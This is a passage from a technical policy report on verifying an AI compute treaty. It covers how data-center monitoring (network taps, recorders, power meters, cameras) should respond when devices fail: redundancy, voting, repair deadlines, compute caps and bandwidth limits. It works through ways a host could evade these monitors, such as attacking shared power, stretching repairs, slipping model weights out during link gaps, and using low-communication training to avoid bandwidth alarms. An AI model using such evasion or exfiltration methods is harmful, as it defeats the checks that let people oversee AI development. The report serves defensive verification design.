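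The comparison is weaker on motive, because a government that closed its own meat plants would face angry farmers and shoppers, while a verifier that let a rival's data center stand idle might face no domestic pressure and could even welcome the delay. The duty to supply working equipment would therefore need a penalty, such as letting the host restart under other checks if a replacement did not arrive in time.

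### The people who use the service

Stopping a facility also harms its customers, some of whom may live in countries that never signed the treaty. People depend on services that run in distant data centers. In November 2026, a Microsoft outage disrupted email, meetings and the company's AI assistant worldwide, and traders had to do business by phone and fax, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia lists medical scanners, air-traffic radar and city traffic systems among the uses of its chips, but many of those chips are inside the equipment itself, where a monitor in an AI data center could not stop them.

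Stopping a small part of a facility need not cause that kind of disruption. If the hypothetical facility has 390 units of 256 accelerators and one unit stops, the others can take over its requests by each doing about 0.3% more work. Users would barely notice unless the facility was already at full capacity. Stopping a training run affects no current users. The risk to the public comes mainly from stopping the whole site or a gateway that serves many units.

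An agreement could require that hospitals and emergency services can move their computing to another facility, as they need to be able to do anyway in case of fire or a power cut. This would be safer than exempting the pods that serve them, because a host that planned to cheat would put its secret work on the exempt pods.

How a facility stops also matters. A sudden power cut breaks off users' answers and destroys any training progress since the last save. If the whole hypothetical facility shut down at once, the local grid would lose about 100 megawatts of demand. In an orderly stop, the pod stops accepting new requests, finishes its current answers, saves its training progress and shuts down.

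If an orderly stop takes ten minutes, 100 accelerators can perform about 2.4 × 10¹⁹ operations in that time, less than 1% of the computation at which the draft treaty starts monitoring a training run. Even the whole site would reach only 2.4% of the level at which the treaty bans a run. The verifier can therefore give the machines time to finish with very little risk. It would be a serious mistake to keep a boundary link open for the same ten minutes, because 7.5 terabytes could leave through it at 100 gigabits per second.

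The boundary link should therefore close at once, while the machines behind it go through an orderly shutdown. Users whose answers pass through that link would lose their connection and have to ask again elsewhere. If a pod's own tap has failed, the pod should save its training progress on its internal drives and keep it there until a new tap is working, because sending it to outside storage would move a complete model past the failed tap.

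## Redundancy, grace periods and partial limits

A boundary link that closes whenever its recorder breaks protects the verifier, but it also disconnects honest users each time. A second recorder makes these outages rarer because the link can stay open while either one works. Where a spare is too expensive or won't fit, the parties can allow time for repairs or slow the machines instead of stopping them.

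### Duplicate devices

Each device in the hypothetical facility is down for 24 hours in every 100,000, or

24 ÷ 100,000 × 8,760 hours ≈ 2.1 hours a year

If two devices do the same job and fail independently, both are down for only

(24 ÷ 100,000)² × 8,760 hours ≈ 0.0005 hours, or about 2 seconds a year

Two devices in the same rack rarely fail independently, because a single power fault, software bug or water leak can disable both. If 10% of failures affect both devices, the pair is down for about 0.21 hours (13 minutes) a year. That is a tenth of the downtime of a single device, but about 400 times that of two devices that fail independently. A third device would hardly help, because most of the same events would disable it too.

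Even the 0.21 hours covers only accidents. A host that wants a monitoring gap will look for something to attack that both recorders need, such as the power cable. If the cable takes 24 hours to repair, the link goes unobserved for longer than it would from a century of accidents. The verifier should therefore judge a pair by the easiest way to disable both recorders.

Cankaya would ideally build each tap from several very simple devices with different supply chains. The devices would compute the same hashes so that the parties can compare the results. This comparison is only useful if the devices have different weaknesses, so they also need to share as little code as possible.

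| What the designers separate | What no longer disables both devices | What still can |
|---|---|---|
| Power | A tripped circuit or a cut cable | A long power cut that outlasts the batteries |
| Suppliers | A design flaw, a bad batch or a hidden trigger in one product | A mistake in the specification that both suppliers followed |
| Locations | A leak, a small fire or an intruder in one room | An attack on the whole building |

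If these measures removed 90% of the shared failures, the pair would be down for a little over one minute a year instead of 13. An attacker would also have to reach two rooms or defeat two products at the same time, which takes more people and leaves more evidence.

The verifier has to trust the duplicate recorder as well. If the verifier's own recorder fails and only one built by the host is left, the host could have altered the record. To avoid this, both recorders could come from the verifier, or one could come from a third country that both sides accept.

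Duplicating recorders is difficult on optical links because each split weakens the signal. The 400-gigabit example link loses 1.44 dB in its fiber and connectors, and each 90/10 splitter adds 0.76 dB of loss. Two splitters would bring the total to 2.96 dB, above the link's budget of 2.7 dB. Dividing the copied light between two recorders would weaken each one's signal by at least 3 dB, but the best ordinary receiver has at most 2.7 dB to spare. The second recorder would therefore need a more sensitive detector or an amplifier, and an attacker would target any amplifier the two recorders shared.

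Duplicates also add repair work. With 2,000 devices instead of 1,000, technicians would have to repair about 175 failures a year, although most would cause no gap in monitoring.

### Two out of three

With two devices, designers have to decide what happens when only one signals a problem. Industrial safety engineers often avoid this choice by installing three. In a chemical plant, for example, three sensors might measure the pressure in a tank, and the plant shuts down when at least two read too high. Engineers call this two-out-of-three voting.

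Suppose each sensor has a 1% chance of signaling danger when there is none and a 1% chance of missing a real danger, and that the sensors' errors are independent:

| Arrangement | False stop | Missed danger |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 1% | 1% |
| Two sensors, either of which can stop the plant | 2% | 0.01% |
| Two sensors, both needed to stop the plant | 0.01% | 2% |
| Three sensors, any two of which can stop the plant | 0.03% | 0.03% |

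With two sensors, making one kind of error rarer roughly doubles the other kind. With three sensors and a majority vote, both kinds become rarer, because two sensors have to make the same mistake at once. If each sensor independently makes a given error 1% of the time, the chance that a particular pair makes it together is 0.01%. There are three possible pairs, so the total chance is about 0.03%, which is about 33 times lower than with one sensor.

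A boundary link could have three recorders and stay open while at least two of them work. Independent failures would then close it for about five seconds a year. If 10% of failures disabled all three, the link would be closed for about 13 minutes a year, the same as with a pair, so a third recorder does not remove the need for separate power, suppliers and locations. It does help to find faults, because the verifier can usually tell which of three recorders is wrong when their hashes differ. With two, it would know only that one of them was wrong.

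A computer that counted the votes would itself be a single point of failure. Relays can do the job without software. Each working recorder holds one relay on, and an electrician wires the relays' contacts so that current reaches the link's transmitter only if at least two relays are on. Inspectors should regularly test the circuit by unplugging the recorders two at a time, because a contact that has stuck closed looks normal until it has to open.

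The three recorders could belong to the host, the verifier and a third party. Neither the host nor the verifier could then close the link alone, which makes sabotage harder than with a single fail-closed device. But while the third party's recorder is out for repair, either of them can close the link by switching off its own. The verifier also has to trust the third party, since the host's recorder and the third party's can keep the link open without the verifier's.

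In Cankaya's design, the host's data is checked by several computers, one from each side and one from a third party, which release a verdict only if they all agree. A single faulty computer can block the verdict, so false stops are more common than under majority voting, but a blocked verdict mostly just causes delay. Aviation, railways and spaceflight also compare the outputs of redundant computers, but Cankaya notes that they usually do so to catch faults, not attackers.

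### Repair deadlines

In a design with a grace period, the facility keeps running while technicians repair the device, and the activity it monitors stops if they miss the deadline. The longest safe grace period is

time the violation needs − time to notice the failure − time to stop the machines

For hidden training, the time needed depends on how many accelerators are unobserved. At the speed assumed earlier, they would reach the 10²⁴ operations at which the draft treaty bans a training run after:

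| Unobserved accelerators | Time to reach the ban |
|---|---|
| 100,000 (the whole site) | 6.9 hours |
| 10,000 | 2.9 days |
| 300 (one pod) | 96 days |

Suppose a power fault disables every tap. If missing status messages alert the verifier within an hour and an orderly stop takes ten minutes, about five hours and 45 minutes remain for repairs.

By this measure, a single pod could safely go unobserved for weeks, but gaps in many pods add up, so a shorter deadline makes sense. It shouldn't be too short, because repairs average 24 hours. If the chance that a repair takes more than *t* hours is *e*^(−*t*/24), 37% of repairs would miss a 24-hour deadline, but only 5% would miss a 72-hour one. The facility's 333 taps together fail about 29 times a year, so the shorter deadline would stop a pod about 11 times a year and the longer one once or twice. In 72 hours, an unobserved pod could do about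 3% of the computing in the smallest banned run.

An outgoing link gets almost no grace period. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, is 70 gigabytes and can cross a 100-gigabit link in under six seconds. A heartbeat may take 410 milliseconds to reveal a failure, and even in that time about five gigabytes can leave. A host that could cause 200 such interruptions might get a one-terabyte model out in pieces.

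The 72-hour grace period should start at the last trustworthy record rather than at the alarm. Otherwise a host could use a tap that had been sending stale commitments for a month and still get the full 72 hours. If the host keeps technicians out, as Iran did at Karaj, the clock should keep running. If the verifier's technicians fail to arrive, the host should get an extension, because otherwise the verifier could stop a pod by not sending them.

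### A cap on the total

A repair deadline limits each gap but not how often gaps occur. A host could also make every repair last as long as the rules allow. In an average honest year, the 29 tap failures leave about 210,000 accelerator-hours unobserved. If the host stretched every repair to 72 hours, the total would be

29.2 × 72 × 300 ≈ 630,000 accelerator-hours

That is enough for about 9 × 10²³ operations, just short of a banned training run. The host would have met every deadline without deliberately breaking any taps.

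A yearly cap on the total prevents this. Because failures and repair times vary, an honest host would exceed 300,000 accelerator-hours in roughly one year in 20. A cap at that level would limit hidden computing to about 43% of the smallest banned run. Once the host had used up its allowance, it would have no grace period for the rest of the year, and every further tap failure would stop its pod immediately. The cap should cover any 12 consecutive months, or the host could use one year's allowance in December and the next in January.

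Each pod also needs its own cap on tap downtime, perhaps seven days a year, because a run that stays in one pod is easier to hide than one that moves between pods. An honest operator should stay well under this cap, since a pod's tap is normally down for only about two hours in an average year. Outgoing links need a cap on the number of interruptions, because even a brief one can release gigabytes of data.

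Baker and colleagues suggest partial penalties for a more general version of the same problem. A violator might commit several ambiguous violations that together amount to a serious one, so the other parties could impose part of a penalty, or the full penalty with some probability, before they have proof. They also list precautionary pauses, in which the verifier can demand that some or all of the host's clusters shut down during an investigation. Because a pause is expensive, they reserve it for extreme cases. Losing the grace period is a milder penalty, and both sides can calculate in advance when it will apply.

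### Slower links instead of stopped machines

If a pod's tap breaks, the parties could restrict what the pod does until the tap is repaired, rather than shut the pod down or let it run at full speed. Restricting it to approved workloads is hard to enforce, because the broken tap was what showed which workloads ran. A bandwidth limit is easier to enforce because it doesn't require knowing what the data means.

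Such a limit can separate large training runs from serving users. In a large training run, many copies of a model work on different data and combine their corrections, called gradients, after each step. Copies that answer users don't need to exchange anything. In *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026) estimate that DeepSeek-R1's gradients would fill about 1.3 terabytes per step, so a training run would need to move roughly 100 gigabytes per second. They estimate that a group of 72 accelerators answering users would need only about one megabyte per second.

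A test of the idea used two servers, each with two Nvidia A100 accelerators, connected by a single 100-gigabit link. Software on each server counted the data that crossed the link while the servers ran different jobs.

| Job | Traffic between the servers |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training of two language models | 2 to 3 gigabytes per second |
| Training with a low-communication method | Bursts of 0.15 to 0.2 gigabytes per second |
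| Generating images | Peaks of about 0.7 megabytes per second |
| Generating text | About 0.01 megabytes per second |

Sarbakysh and Moskvin propose a limit of one megabyte per second. Every user-facing job stayed below it once the model had loaded. They tried to evade detection with DiLoCo, a low-communication method in which two servers each trained alone for 500 steps before combining their results. This cut the total traffic from more than ten terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, but the bursts still stood out clearly and triggered the alarm.

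Slowing that traffic would be a weaker defense than detecting it. At one megabyte per second, ten terabytes take 116 days to transfer, but 100 gigabytes take only 28 hours. If the servers combined their results a tenth as often, the transfers might take less than three hours, though the model might learn less well. A limiter therefore also needs an alarm for total volume. The prototype's alarm goes off at two gigabytes in an hour, which is just over half the speed limit if the traffic is constant. A host that ran DiLoCo slowly enough to avoid the alarm would need about 50 hours to transfer the 100 gigabytes.

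The experiment was small, but companies often spread one large model over dozens of accelerators in many servers, which then have to exchange much more data. The limit would have to apply to traffic in and out of such a group, so it would not restrict training inside the group. Sarbakysh and Moskvin also warn that reinforcement learning consists largely of inference, and that some training methods change only a small fraction of a model's weights, so neither may need much bandwidth between groups. These problems matter less for a gap of up to 72 hours in one pod than they would for a permanent limit.

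Loading a model also breaks the limit, because one terabyte would take more than 11 days at one megabyte per second. This is inconvenient if the limit is permanent, so Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest exceptions for rare bursts or a loading server that the verifier trusts. During a tap failure, the restriction is useful because the pod can keep serving the model already in its memory, but the host can't quickly bring in a different one over the network. The host could still switch models if another is already stored on the pod's internal drives.

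Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* proposes restricting pods at all times. Each pod would have only the machines, memory, storage and outside bandwidth needed to serve models up to a fixed size reasonably efficiently. The aim is to rule out secret training of models larger than the current leading ones. The host would have much less to exploit if a tap broke, but it would also have less freedom to use its hardware for other work while the monitoring equipment was working.

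Bandwidth limits are of little use at the facility's outer boundary, where a stolen model would leave by the same route as users' answers. If 100,000 accelerators each produce 2,000 tokens per second at two bytes per token, the answers need 3.2 gigabits per second. At that speed, a one-terabyte model could be sent out in 42 minutes. A limit low enough to prevent the theft would also stop the service. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), from MIRI, where Cankaya works, calculates that a 70-billion-parameter model would take over three years to leave at five kilobits per second. That rate would carry only about 300 tokens per second for the whole facility, less than one accelerator produces.

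### How the limiter should fail

A limiter can also break, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin do not specify what should happen then. Their software runs on the host's own servers, so the host could falsify its reports. If a limiter built this way crashed, the link might return to full speed while the pod had no working tap. They mention an Amodo prototype that limits bandwidth with separate network processors. If all traffic passed through such a processor, its failure would probably cut the link completely.

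A safer design would make the slow speed the default. Each pod could have a fast fiber connection and a slow one, such as a 10-megabit Ethernet port, which cannot carry more than 1.25 megabytes per second. A relay would connect the fiber only while the tap signaled that it was recording. If the tap, the relay's power or the signal wire failed, the fiber would disconnect and only the slow port would remain, so the limit would hold without depending on software.

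If each of a pod's 300 accelerators produces 2,000 tokens per second, the pod needs 1.2 megabytes per second for plain text, which the slow port could just carry. In practice, users would notice delays, because formatting and addresses add data to each answer and images take more data than text. A one-terabyte model would take more than nine days to leave the pod, three times the repair deadline. Hashing 1.25 megabytes per second is easy, so the slow port could have its own small recorder and battery. The pod's output, including any from banned use of a permitted model, would then stay on record during most tap failures.

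The relay in this arrangement could stick, so inspectors would have to test it. The host could also run an extra cable around the relay, so a camera would have to cover it. The arrangement wouldn't suit a pod in the middle of a large training run, because the slow port couldn't carry the gradients and the host would have to move that part of the work to a spare pod.

### Cover from the other layers

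When a tap fails, the other five layers in Baker and colleagues' proposal can still provide evidence. Security features in the chips would be especially useful because they could log a pod's work for as long as the chips were running, even if the tap failed. But Baker and colleagues doubt that current chips are secure enough for this, and solving the problem might mean replacing millions of chips.

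The layers also protect each other, because a host that deliberately disables a tap needs someone to do it, and that person could tell the verifier or reveal it in an interview. Baker and colleagues count 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, which shows how many people might know about a large secret project. But breaking one tap and running a job for three days would take far fewer people, perhaps a handful chosen for their loyalty. These numbers could shrink further as AI takes over more engineering work.

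For illustration, suppose that during a tap failure the power meter has a 30% chance of revealing a violation, and human sources and intelligence agencies have a 10% chance each. If they are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 43%

This is well above the roughly 20% that deterred the host in the earlier example, where it would lose four times as much from exposure as it would gain by cheating. If the meter also fails, the chance of exposure drops to 19%, and cheating becomes worthwhile. A pod should therefore stop if its tap and meter are both down. This rule would rarely affect honest hosts, because independent failures would take down both devices in the same pod only about once in 70 years across the whole facility.

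Layers of monitoring can share weaknesses, just as duplicate recorders can. One power cut can disable both the taps and the meters, and one carefully chosen group of accomplices can defeat both whistleblower programs and interviews. MIRI is more optimistic about layers in general, because the verifier can keep adding ways to catch a host that has to stay hidden. That advantage grows only if defeating each new layer requires a different kind of attack.

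### A rule for each device

The table gives a rule for each kind of device in the hypothetical facility, assuming a treaty that restricts training, chips and uses. The deadlines follow from the illustrative figures above.

| Device that fails | What happens at once | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary gateway | Outside traffic stops until a standby gateway takes over. The pods behind it keep running. | None |
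| Internal tap | The pod drops to its slow port and leaves any large training run. | The pod stops after 72 hours. |
| Power meter | The pod keeps running at full speed. | The pod stops after 30 days. |
| Camera over racks | The machines keep running, and nobody enters without a guard from each side. | Inspectors count the chips within seven days. |
| Camera over taps and cables | The machines keep running, and guards from both sides stand watch. | Inspectors check every part the camera covered within 24 hours. |

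The gateway fails closed because a model can be sent out of the data center in seconds and can't be retrieved. A boundary link should also close if two of its three recorders fail. A standby gateway makes failing closed affordable. If each of the 390 units had a second gateway, and 10% of the first gateway's failures also disabled the second, the expected loss from day-long outages would fall from $3.4 million a year to about $340,000. Users would still have to reconnect when the standby took over, unless the two gateways shared their connection tables, which would give an attacker a common target.

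An internal tap gets a grace period because one pod can't train a large model in three days, and the slow port limits how much data can leave the pod. If the slow port has no recorder, or its recorder fails too, the boundary recorders still record anything sent to the outside world. After the repair, the pod should go through the memory wipe before it returns to full speed.

The power meter gets the longest deadline because the tap still shows what the pod is doing. The building's main meter can't replace it permanently, because a pod that draws 300 kilowatts accounts for only 0.3% of the facility's 100 megawatts, which could fall within the main meter's measurement error.

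Shutting down the machines would not make up for a failed camera, since someone can remove a server or splice a cable just as easily when the power is off. The response to a camera failure has to protect the hardware itself. A second camera on separate power should already cover the same area as each camera over taps and cables, because adding a hidden link takes minutes and guards might not arrive in time.

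When many devices fail together, the deadline should shorten as the number of unobserved accelerators rises, down to the five hours and 45 minutes calculated for the whole site. This rule has to override the others. If a fault disabled every tap in the building, a 72-hour deadline would allow more than ten times as long as a banned training run needs. The slow ports would make such a run much harder, but they might have failed in the same event.
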